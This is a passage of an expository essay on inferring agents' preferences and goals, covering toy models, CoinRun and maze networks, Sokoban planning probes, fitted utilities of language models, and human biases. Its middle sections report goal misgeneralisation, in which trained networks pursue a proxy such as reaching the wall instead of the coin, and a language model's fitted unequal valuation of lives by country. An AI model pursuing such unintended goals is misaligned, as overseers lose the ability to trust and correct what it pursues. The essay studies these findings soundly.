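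He then gives the robot preferences about its own preferences. It wants only the preferences that involve bins to matter, and this is strong enough to remove every preference about the belt, including the odd values. It also wants to treat rubes and bleggs symmetrically, but this is too weak to make the two sets of preferences equal, so it only brings them closer together. Finally, it wants the method to give less weight to preferences that vary a lot between wordings. The final utility function mixes the results with and without this correction, in proportions that depend on how much weight the standard method gets by default.

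Next, Armstrong adds a second robot that does the same job. When asked beforehand, the first robot cares equally about the objects each robot sorts. When asked partway through, it cares more about the objects it sorts itself until it has caught up with the other robot. The two answers lead to different utility functions. If the robot wants to go by its future opinion but wrongly predicts what that will be, the method uses the opinion the robot will actually have.

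The definitions don't clearly cover purple objects. The robot could ignore them, treat a purple cube as a partial rube, or use the two spare bins for things in between. All three options extend the same utility function, and the robot's behaviour with red and blue objects doesn't determine which is right. A purple icosahedron is even harder to classify. This robot might group it with the rubes because it has sharp edges, while another might group it with the bleggs because it is nearly round.

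Armstrong specified much of the model by hand. He wanted to start with an agent from the machine learning literature, but couldn't find one that was suitable and transparent enough, so he invented the robot and its preferences. He assumed that its internal symbols already refer to the right things in the room. He also assumed that a learning algorithm would recognise different wordings of a question as the same question and ignore small differences between floor tiles. He says this part would benefit most from a real agent. He also chose the formula, the rule for unrelated categories and the default weight. The Future of Life Institute's *Synthesizing a human’s preferences into a utility function with Stuart Armstrong* (2019) describes such choices as part of the proposal, in which people have to build the right assumptions and method of synthesis into the machine.

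The model can't show that Armstrong's method gives correct answers, because the robot's preferences conflict and there is no single utility function to recover. We can only judge whether the result seems reasonable. The model was more useful for exposing faults. Calculating the values on the belt revealed an oddity that would have been easy to miss in a general description, and Armstrong thinks the exercise points to a cleaner way of combining preferences. He had already revised his definition of a partial preference while preparing the model. *Toy model piece 1 partial preferences revisited* explains that the old definition compared two fixed possibilities, so it couldn't express even a simple thought like "the more people smile, the better".

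One commenter on the model worries about people's answers to questions like those put to the robot. People find it hard to use a scale consistently when some things matter thousands of times more than others, and may not realize it. The robot's answers vary, but Armstrong gave them no hidden systematic error, so the model can't show whether his method would detect one.

### Stipulating what is in dispute

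Armstrong's robot has preferences because he gave it some, and the corridor agent has a utility function because its designer gave it one. The designers also decided where each agent ends and its environment begins, and what its preferences are about. Critics can fairly object that all of this is in dispute for a mouse. Recovering a utility function that someone wrote into a program can't show that mice have one.

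Defenders can reply that they are testing whether their method will find a utility function of a certain kind if a system has one. This can matter even to someone who doubts that mice have utility functions, because if the method often misses utility functions that are there, its failure to find one in a mouse is weak evidence that the mouse has none.

Experimenters can also include agents that have no utility function, as controls. They might test a method on both coin-collecting robots and check whether it finds stored values in only one of them. They could also test it on a cart that steers by rolling dice. If the method finds a rich set of goals in the cart, it finds goals even in agents that have none.

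This answers much of the objection, but controls need known correct answers too, and knowing how a machine works doesn't always provide them. Braitenberg's aggressive cart is one example. Another is the robot with crossed wires, whose designer could draw every wire and still not know whether it wants the crumb or the cheese. The answers are therefore reliable only for agents people already agree about. It makes sense to start with those agents, as one might check a new thermometer in melting ice, but a method's success on them won't settle the disputed cases.

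### Lessons from the blocks world

Around 1970, Terry Winograd wrote SHRDLU, a program that could follow typed instructions and answer questions about coloured blocks on a simulated table. Many researchers hoped to reach everyday intelligence by enlarging such "microworlds" and joining them together. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus argued that this couldn't work, because a microworld is not a small piece of the everyday world. SHRDLU could report which blocks it owned because they carried a label, but it lacked the knowledge of gifts, loans and theft that is part of a person's understanding of owning.

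The roboticist Rodney Brooks made a related complaint in *Intelligence without Representation* (1991). He argued that when researchers described the world as blocks with positions, they did the difficult part themselves and left the program an easy puzzle. A real robot has to get from a stream of camera images to "there is a block on the table", and Brooks thought this kind of abstraction is the essence of intelligence. He wanted to build complete robots, however simple, that worked in ordinary surroundings from the start.

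Later developments have supported Dreyfus's negative claim. The programs that eventually handled ordinary language learned it from vast amounts of text and were not extensions of SHRDLU. Success with a toy agent may likewise depend on what the designer left out of its world. But Dreyfus and Brooks were objecting to inferring success in a large world from success in a small one. They gave no reason to think that a definition that fails in a small world might still be right in general.

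Brooks's complaint is the more serious one here, because the designers of toy agents usually do what he complained about. Most attribution methods also need someone to pick out the agent first, and for a mouse in a meadow that step may be most of the problem. Researchers can leave that step to the method, for example by giving it a grid of unlabeled cells, as Oesterheld and Biehl do. But then even toy worlds become hard to analyze. Oesterheld never calculated a glider's utility function, and Biehl tested his definitions on systems with only two variables.

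### When a simple model supports a claim about the world

We can't find out what a toy world leaves out by running tests inside it. If Bird and Layzell had run their search on a simulated circuit board without radio waves, every test would have gone well, and the radio trick would never have appeared. Similarly, we can't learn from the corridor whether a method that works there depends on something that mice lack. Philosophers of science have studied the same question for simple models in economics and physics.

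The economist Robert Sugden's *Credible Worlds* (2000) uses Thomas Schelling's model of segregation to examine how we can learn about the real world from a toy model. Schelling placed two kinds of coin on a board and moved any coin that had too few neighbours of its own kind. Even when the rule lets a coin stay where most of its neighbours are of the other kind, the board usually ends up sharply divided. Sugden argues that we reason from the model to a real city much as we reason from some cities to others. The inference is stronger if the model describes a world that could be real, given what we know about how people behave, and if the result still holds when details such as the shape of the board change.

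By this standard, a claim about toy agents should still hold when their memory, errors and environment are changed before anyone extends it to mice. Many claims would not. For example, the corridor agent goes right from cell 1 only if its discount factor is high enough, and an experimenter who had tried only high values might have concluded that it always goes right from there.

In *Understanding (with) Toy Models* (2018), Alexander Reutlinger, Dominik Hangleiter and Stephan Hartmann distinguish toy models by whether they belong to a larger theory. A model of one planet orbiting the Sun is very simple, but it belongs to Newton's mechanics, which has passed many tests and lets us estimate how much the missing planets matter. Such a model can explain how something actually happens. Schelling's board belongs to no such theory, so by itself it shows only how segregation could happen.

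Most toy agents seem closer to Schelling's board. They are based on expected utility theory, which, as a description of people, fails some of its best-known tests, such as Allais's. We also can't use the theory to work out how large an error we make by leaving out a mouse's habits or moods. Toy agents can therefore show how a desire might produce some behaviour, or how a method might lead us to mistake one desire for another, but we need other evidence to show that either happens in mice.

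Some results from toy worlds are proofs, so they hold even if the toy doesn't resemble the real world. The theorem that any reward function fits any policy, given a suitable planner, applies to everything that has a policy. The corridor and the woman who drinks tea help us see why the theorem is true, but they don't need to be realistic. Counterexamples don't need to be realistic either. Negative results from toy worlds therefore carry over to real agents far more easily than positive ones.

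### Starting from animals and trained systems

Some researchers would rather begin with the systems they want to understand. *Neuroscience Needs Behavior* questions whether examining the processors is the best way to learn about the processes that govern behaviour. It uses Jonas and Kording's chip study to argue for studying behaviour carefully first. On this view, the study shows that even many recordings reveal little to someone who has no good account of what the system is doing.

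An animal already has all the relevant features, so nobody has to guess which ones to include. We have no independent record of its goals to check our conclusions against, but a good experiment can partly make up for that. In 1981 the psychologists Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson trained rats to press a lever for food pellets, then made them ill after they ate the same pellets elsewhere. When the rats returned to the lever, which no longer delivered pellets, they pressed it less than rats that still liked the food. The lever itself had never made them ill, so they seem to have pressed it to get the pellets. Later work found that after much longer training, rats often keep pressing even when the food has made them ill, as if from habit.

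This test distinguishes two kinds of rat, much as doubling the stored value of gold coins would distinguish the two coin-collecting robots. Its designers had to think of the two possible mechanisms, but they didn't need a general theory of desire or a toy world. However, the test covers only one lever and one food. To learn a rat's whole utility function, researchers would need very many such experiments and some way to combine the results, and they would face the same difficulties that Armstrong met with his robot.

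For AI, the corresponding proposal is to study real systems while they are still weak. A commenter on *MIRI's Approach* suggests testing safety on a population of a hundred childlike AIs and keeping the safest designs as the population grows and becomes more intelligent. This avoids having to generalize from toys to trained systems, but the results still might not carry over from weak systems to strong ones, because a design that is safe only because its agents can't think of anything harmful to do would pass the early tests.

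A trained network is in some ways an ideal subject, since researchers can read every number in it, run it as often as they like and change any part, as Jonas and Kording could with their chip. The developers often also know the reward they used in training. But training only selects networks whose behaviour earned that reward in the situations that came up. A network could have earned it while pursuing something else that happened to go with it, so researchers can't infer what the network pursues from the reward alone.

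## What happened when the methods were applied to trained networks and people

CoinRun is a simple video game in which a character starts at the left of a level, dodges enemies and obstacles, and collects a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained neural networks to play it, rewarding them only for collecting the coin. In every training level the coin lay at the far right, next to a wall, and the networks learned to reach it reliably. When the researchers put the coin in random places, the networks still dodged the obstacles, but they ran to the right-hand end and generally ignored the coin.

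Unlike the corridor agent, these networks didn't calculate their moves from the reward function. In the training levels, "get the coin" and "get to the right-hand end" always earned the same reward. Langosco and colleagues compare this to the experimental ambiguity that Amin and Singh described. They call the result goal misgeneralisation, meaning that in a new situation the network keeps its skills but uses them to pursue something other than the reward.

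An observer who only counted coins could miss this, because a character that runs to the right bumps into many coins by accident. In *CoinRun* (2023), a network trained in the same way got the coin in 59.13% of the test levels, which could be mistaken for a moderate desire for coins, but the paper's baseline agent got it in 55.50%. The difference may only mean that the trained network was better at avoiding monsters and lava.

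Even "get to the right-hand end" could mean either of two goals, moving right or reaching the wall. To separate them, Langosco and colleagues made the end wall permeable. The character reached the wall 114 times, and each time it went through and kept moving right. The agent also has a critic, which estimates how much reward is still to come and helps to train the part that chooses the moves. The critic's estimates were highest just in front of the wall, and a visible coin made no discernible difference to them. These estimates look more like a stored utility function than anything else in the agent does, but someone who read them as one would have wrongly predicted that the character would stop at the wall.

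The failure is easy to fix once someone knows about it. Placing the coin at random in 2% of the training levels greatly improved the results. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment and found that a network trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level went for coins wherever they were placed. But the designer has to know which features to separate. In another of Langosco and colleagues' games, a network learned to find a yellow diagonal line in a maze. Offered a yellow gem and a red line, it went to the gem 89% of the time, so it had learned the colour more than the shape. In a third game, a network had to collect keys to open chests, and only opening chests earned a reward. Chests outnumbered keys two to one in training. When the researchers reversed the ratio, the network went out of its way to collect keys it could never use.

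Langosco and colleagues define goal misgeneralisation with the formula that Orseau and colleagues used to tell agents from devices, and they tested the definition in a small gridworld. The possible goals were all the squares the agent could reach. When the goal had moved and the agent still went confidently to its old position, the formula gave a probability above 99.9% that it was an agent. When the agent had only memorised a route and got stuck after starting somewhere else, the probability was about 7%. Both results are correct, but the gridworld is also a toy environment. Langosco and colleagues say that in large environments the calculation quickly becomes intractable and it is hard to choose a sensible list of goals. For CoinRun, they instead guessed a likely goal and designed a level to test the guess.

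### Cheese in the network

In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) searched for the learned goal inside one of Langosco and colleagues' networks, which controls a mouse looking for cheese in a maze. During training, the cheese was always in the 5 × 5 block of squares at the top right.

The researchers first studied the network's behaviour in about 5,000 new mazes, each with a fork where one path led to the cheese and the other to the top right corner. The network reached the cheese in 71.4% of them. The researchers could predict which way it would go with 82.4% accuracy from three distances: from the cheese to the corner, from the fork to the cheese in a straight line, and from the fork to the cheese along the path.

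A single utility function could explain part of this. If the mouse valued both the cheese and the corner and discounted by the number of steps, it would go to the cheese when the cheese was close. But straight-line distance helped to predict its choice even after Mini and colleagues had allowed for the number of steps. Cheese just behind a wall seems to attract the mouse more than cheese that is equally far to walk but further away on the screen, which makes little sense for an agent that cares about eating cheese and knows where the walls are. Mini and colleagues conclude that the network has several goals, and that seeing cheese nearby activates one of them. An observer could keep to one utility function by making the value of cheese depend on straight-line distance, but could equally call the dependence a planning error, since the behaviour is consistent with both.

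The researchers examined the network's activations, the numbers it calculates from each picture of the maze. About halfway through the calculation, the activations form 128 channels, each a 16 × 16 grid of numbers. In 11 of these channels, high numbers marked the position of the cheese. To test whether the network used these 11 channels, the researchers replaced their values with those from another maze. The network's preferred move at the fork changed in 40% of 200 mazes when the other maze had its cheese in a different place, but in only 11% when the cheese was in the same place.

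The researchers could steer the mouse by raising one activation out of 32,768, which often sent it towards the part of the maze matching that activation, but places far from the route to the top right corner were harder to target. Moving the cheese itself worked better than any edit, so the network must also track the cheese in ways they hadn't found.

This resembles doubling the stored value of gold coins in the first coin-collecting robot, but the edit makes the network act as if the cheese were somewhere else, which is more like changing a belief than a desire. How much the cheese matters compared with the corner must depend on how the rest of the network uses that information, and nobody has found a number there that corresponds to the robot's stored value.

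### Plans in Sokoban

In the corridor, the planner was a short, readable program. Sokoban is a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets in a small walled grid. Pushing a box into the wrong corner can make the puzzle impossible, so planning ahead helps. Networks trained only by reward, with no built-in model of the game, can play it well, and they play better with extra time before moving. This suggests that they plan, but a large collection of rules of thumb might produce the same behaviour.

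Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, looked for the plan itself. They guessed that the network would record, for each square, whether it was going to push a box off that square and in which direction. They trained linear probes, which are very simple classifiers, to read this from the activations for that square. The probes did far better than similar classifiers given only the board, so the network had already computed much of the answer. When the predictions were drawn as arrows, they formed paths that connected boxes to targets. The paths grew forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, and sometimes changed when a route turned out to be blocked. The predictions improved if the researchers held the player still for five steps.

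To test whether the network acted on these plans, the researchers built 400 levels with a short route and a longer one. Half the levels offered these routes to the player, and the other half offered them for a box. The network normally took the short route. The researchers then added the probes' patterns to its activations, marking the short route as unused and the start of the long route as the way to go. When they did this in the network's last layer, the player took the long route in 98.8% of cases and sent the box along it in 80.6%. Patterns from untrained probes, adjusted to a similar strength, had the same effect in 27.8% and 4.1% of cases.

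Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, partly worked out the mechanism in a network of this type. Certain channels store the direction in which a box will move from each square, and the connections between them extend a path by one move at a time. Obstacles put negative values into these channels. The values spread back along a blocked path and erase its last few steps, which allows another path to replace it.

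This is good evidence that a network can contain a planner that nobody wrote. It is weaker evidence about utilities. The decoded plan shows which route the network will take, and the targets are visible on the board, but many reward functions would lead to the same plan. The approach also needed a good guess about what to look for. Each push in Sokoban affects only neighbouring squares, so a plan made of squares and directions was a natural guess. There is no equally obvious guess for a network that writes text.

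### Fitting utilities to a language model's answers

A language model has no map and no ready-made list of outcomes it might care about, so Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, supplied a list of 500 short descriptions, such as "You receive a kayak" and "Global poverty rates decline by 10%". They showed 23 language models two descriptions at a time and asked which state of the world they would prefer, allowing only the answers "A" and "B". They asked most questions repeatedly and with the descriptions in both orders.

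They then fitted a model that goes back to the psychologist Louis Thurstone. Each outcome x has an average utility μₓ and a variance σₓ², which allows for inconsistent answers. The probability of choosing x over y is

P(x over y) = Φ( (μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²) )

where Φ turns a number of standard deviations into a probability. For example, suppose a horse has an average utility 1 higher than a kayak and both variances are 0.5. The fraction is then 1, and the language model should choose the horse about 84% of the time.

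This is a real test, unlike the function that fits the rock, because the fit uses only a thousand numbers to predict the answers to all 124,750 possible pairs of outcomes. When Mazeika and colleagues checked the fit on pairs they had left out, it predicted more capable models' answers more accurately. In the largest models, preferences were cyclic in fewer than 1% of triples, compared with a quarter if a coin toss decided every answer. As models became more capable, the utilities of lotteries also came closer to the average utility of their prizes. In open questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models gave the answer with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time.

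Linear probes could also predict the utilities from larger models' activations almost as well as the direct fit did. This only shows that the activations contain the information. In Sokoban, Bush and colleagues went further and changed the representations their probes had found, which changed the agent's behaviour.

The most widely discussed result was a calculation of how many lives in one country were worth one in another. Mazeika and colleagues based it on curves of the form U(N) = a × ln N + b, fitted to the utility of saving N people from each country. For OpenAI's GPT-4o, about ten American lives came out equal to one Japanese life. Because the curves are logarithmic, differences in utility look larger when expressed as ratios of lives. If both curves have the same a, a tenfold ratio corresponds to a utility gap of a × ln 10, or about 2.3a, the same as the gap between saving ten people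 and saving a hundred from one country. A gap of that size would still indicate a clear preference.

### Changing the format of the question

*Randomness, Not Representation* (Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) asked GPT-4o to compare lives in the same 11 countries, but had it answer on a scale instead of choosing between two options. On a four-point scale with no neutral answer, the model ranked some countries above others, as in the original study. On a five-point scale that included "No preference", it chose that answer for every pair.

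The neutral answers don't prove that the earlier ranking of countries was noise. Mazeika and colleagues had found that models often respond to near ties by always choosing "A" or always "B". Averaging over both orders turns that habit into an even split, so something more systematic must have produced the ranking. But an agent that really valued one life ten times as much as another would have no reason to call them equal, unless it had been trained to. Perhaps the fitted function ranks possible answers to a forced choice rather than states of the world. These possibilities are hard to tell apart when the only evidence is what the model says.

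Mazeika and colleagues had found that the utilities of GPT-4o and a smaller version of it changed little when the questions were asked in seven languages, contained typing errors, used different labels for the options, or appeared in the middle of a programming task. So rewording a forced choice made little difference, while adding a neutral answer made the preference between countries disappear. Khan and colleagues also found large effects of format when they gave 180 ordinary opinion survey questions to GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Llama 3.1 405B and Mistral Large. Reversing the order of the answers, or asking for a number instead of the text of an answer, often moved the results by more than the typical difference between countries in the human data.

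Studies from 2026 confirm that the utilities are easy to fit and give more reason to doubt what they mean. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) repeated the fit for seven models on several kinds of outcome, and in every case it predicted more than 85% of the held-back answers. The researchers then asked each model to write a competition entry and told it what a sponsor would fund if the entry won. Half of the prompts offered an outcome the model ranked high, and the other half one it ranked low. If the utilities guide what the model does, it should write better entries for the outcomes it prefers. This is a better test than asking more questions, because it measures whether stated preferences affect anything besides other stated preferences. The paper reports a gap between utility and behaviour.

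A model's answers can also be consistent without being stable. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) gave five models the same moral trade-offs in two orders. The order changed whether the answers were transitive in only 8 of 30 sets by one criterion, and in 5 by a stricter one. But in 26 of the 30, it changed the ranking or whether there was one. In one set, Grok ranked a principle first in the original order and second from last in the reversed order. An observer could have derived a plausible utility function from either order alone, but the two functions would have disagreed.

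The size of such effects depends on the model. In *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?* (2026), the small model Llama 3.2 3B always chose the first option, while GPT-4o showed little or no bias towards either position.

### One ranking or several

Mazeika and colleagues treat inconsistent answers as noise around a single ranking. *Incoherent Values?* (2026) found that the inconsistencies are concentrated in certain kinds of value, whereas simple noise should affect all kinds equally.

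In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) propose that a model switches between several consistent rankings. This resembles the case of the three directors, whose combined votes formed a cycle although each director's own ranking was consistent. They tested seven models that anyone can download: DeepSeek-R1 14B, GPT-OSS 20B, Gemma 3 12B, Gemma 4 31B, OLMo 3 7B, Qwen 2.5 14B and Qwen 3.6 35B. Each model compared 50 items in each of four tasks: which joke is funnier, which person a runaway car should hit, which American city has more people, and which isotope has the longer half-life.

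If choices come from one ranking with the same amount of random noise for every item, and A beats B 60% of the time and B beats C 70% of the time, then A must beat C at least 70% of the time. The models broke this kind of rule more often than chance would explain, even when the researchers kept the wording and order of the questions fixed. A mixture of rankings also predicted held-out answers better than a single ranking.

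Breaking the rule doesn't refute Mazeika and colleagues' version, which lets the noise differ between outcomes. Suppose A always scores 2, B always scores 1, and C averages 0 with a standard deviation of 10. A beats B every time but beats C only 58% of the time, which breaks the rule even though there is only one ranking. But different amounts of noise can't produce a cycle of majorities, because the outcome with the higher average always wins more than half the time. Chawla and colleagues report one such cycle in GPT-OSS 20B, which chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, the executive rather than an old woman, and the old woman rather than the athlete.

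It is less clear that the separate rankings are sets of values. For city populations, which have only one correct order, the method found the equivalent of about three rankings in DeepSeek-R1 and nearly five in OLMo 3. Those can't be different values, so the method must also pick up muddled knowledge. Its estimates were also less reliable in tests on artificial data with five rankings. On the moral question, the estimates ranged from a single ranking for Gemma 4 31B to nearly five for DeepSeek-R1.

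Language models also lack a toy agent's clear boundary. Mazeika and colleagues asked Llama 3.3 70B to answer as various American politicians and fitted utilities to each set of answers. The utilities fitted to its answers as Bernie Sanders had a correlation of 0.98 with those for Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez and 0.13 with those for Donald Trump. The same parameters produced very different utility functions depending on a line in the prompt. If the agent is the network alone, it has no single utility function. If the agent is the network together with a prompt, it may have one for each character. Most users never ask for a character, but developers train models to behave as a particular assistant, and the fitted utilities may belong to that assistant.

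In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025), Rajcic and Søgaard argue from difficulties of this kind that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, either from behaviour or by looking for goals inside a model. They think researchers should study how goal-directed behaviour emerges in simulations of many interacting agents. Their argument fits the language models better than the game networks. Two careful observers can disagree about whether "No preference" or the forced choice shows GPT-4o's actual preference. They might also disagree about whether to call the maze network's response to the position of the cheese a goal, but probably not about whether the network responds to it, since either of them could edit the channels and watch the mouse turn round.

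### When people's errors follow a pattern

Even people's answers to direct questions may be a poor guide to their preferences, and the usual alternative is to infer those preferences from what they do. Most methods for doing this allow only for random errors. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (2015), by Owain Evans and colleagues, examines what goes wrong when the errors are systematic, using examples of people choosing where to eat.

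Suppose a man lives six minutes from a doughnut shop. A vegetarian café is eight minutes away in the other direction, and the route there passes a second branch of the doughnut shop after seven minutes. Every Saturday he sets off for the café but stops at the second branch and eats a doughnut. No fixed ranking of doughnuts and the café explains this. If he prefers doughnuts, he should go to the nearer branch, and if he prefers the café, he should walk for one more minute. A method that assumes errors are random has to treat his choice as the same chance mistake every week, or as evidence that he likes the second branch's doughnuts better, even though they are identical.

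Hyperbolic discounting explains his behaviour. Suppose a doughnut is worth 6 to him and the café 10, and he divides each value by one plus the delay in minutes. At home, the nearer doughnut is worth 6/7, or 0.86, the one at the second branch 6/8, or 0.75, and the café 10/9, or 1.11, so he sets off for the café. At the door of the second branch, the doughnut is worth 6 and the café, a minute away, only 10/2 = 5, so he chooses the doughnut. If he foresaw this, he might take a detour that avoided the shop and got him to the café in ten minutes. At home, that is worth 10/11, or 0.91, still more than the nearer doughnut. An observer who allowed only for random errors would see the detour as another mistake, although it is good evidence that he wants to eat at the café.

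Evans and colleagues built a method that infers such biases along with preferences, and it also allows for false beliefs. When they showed human volunteers the same choices, the volunteers also explained them by systematic errors. This agreement suggests that the method captures some of how people interpret each other. But the volunteers were judging the choices rather than making them, so their answers show only that the inferences seem natural, and the inferences could still be wrong.

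*Human irrationality* (2021) simulated people with various biases and found that treating them as merely noisy could be worse than ignoring their behaviour. An observer who modelled the bias correctly could even learn more from an irrational person than from a rational one. For example, suppose two rewards, one worth 1 and the other 4, are close to a dangerous hole. A rational person keeps away from the hole whichever reward is larger, so an observer learns nothing about the rewards from her choice. An optimist takes the risk and heads for the larger reward, so the observer can tell which one it is.

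Someone still has to supply the correct bias. In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (2019), Rohin Shah and colleagues tried to learn the planner from data instead. This sometimes worked better than assuming the wrong bias, but a learned planner is only approximate, and the resulting errors outweighed the gain. They suggested combining learning with what psychologists already know about human biases.

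In all of this work on biases, the choices came from simulated agents or invented examples. The researchers knew which bias was present because they had put it there. A real man who eats a doughnut every Saturday would raise the same question as the man who turns off his alarm.
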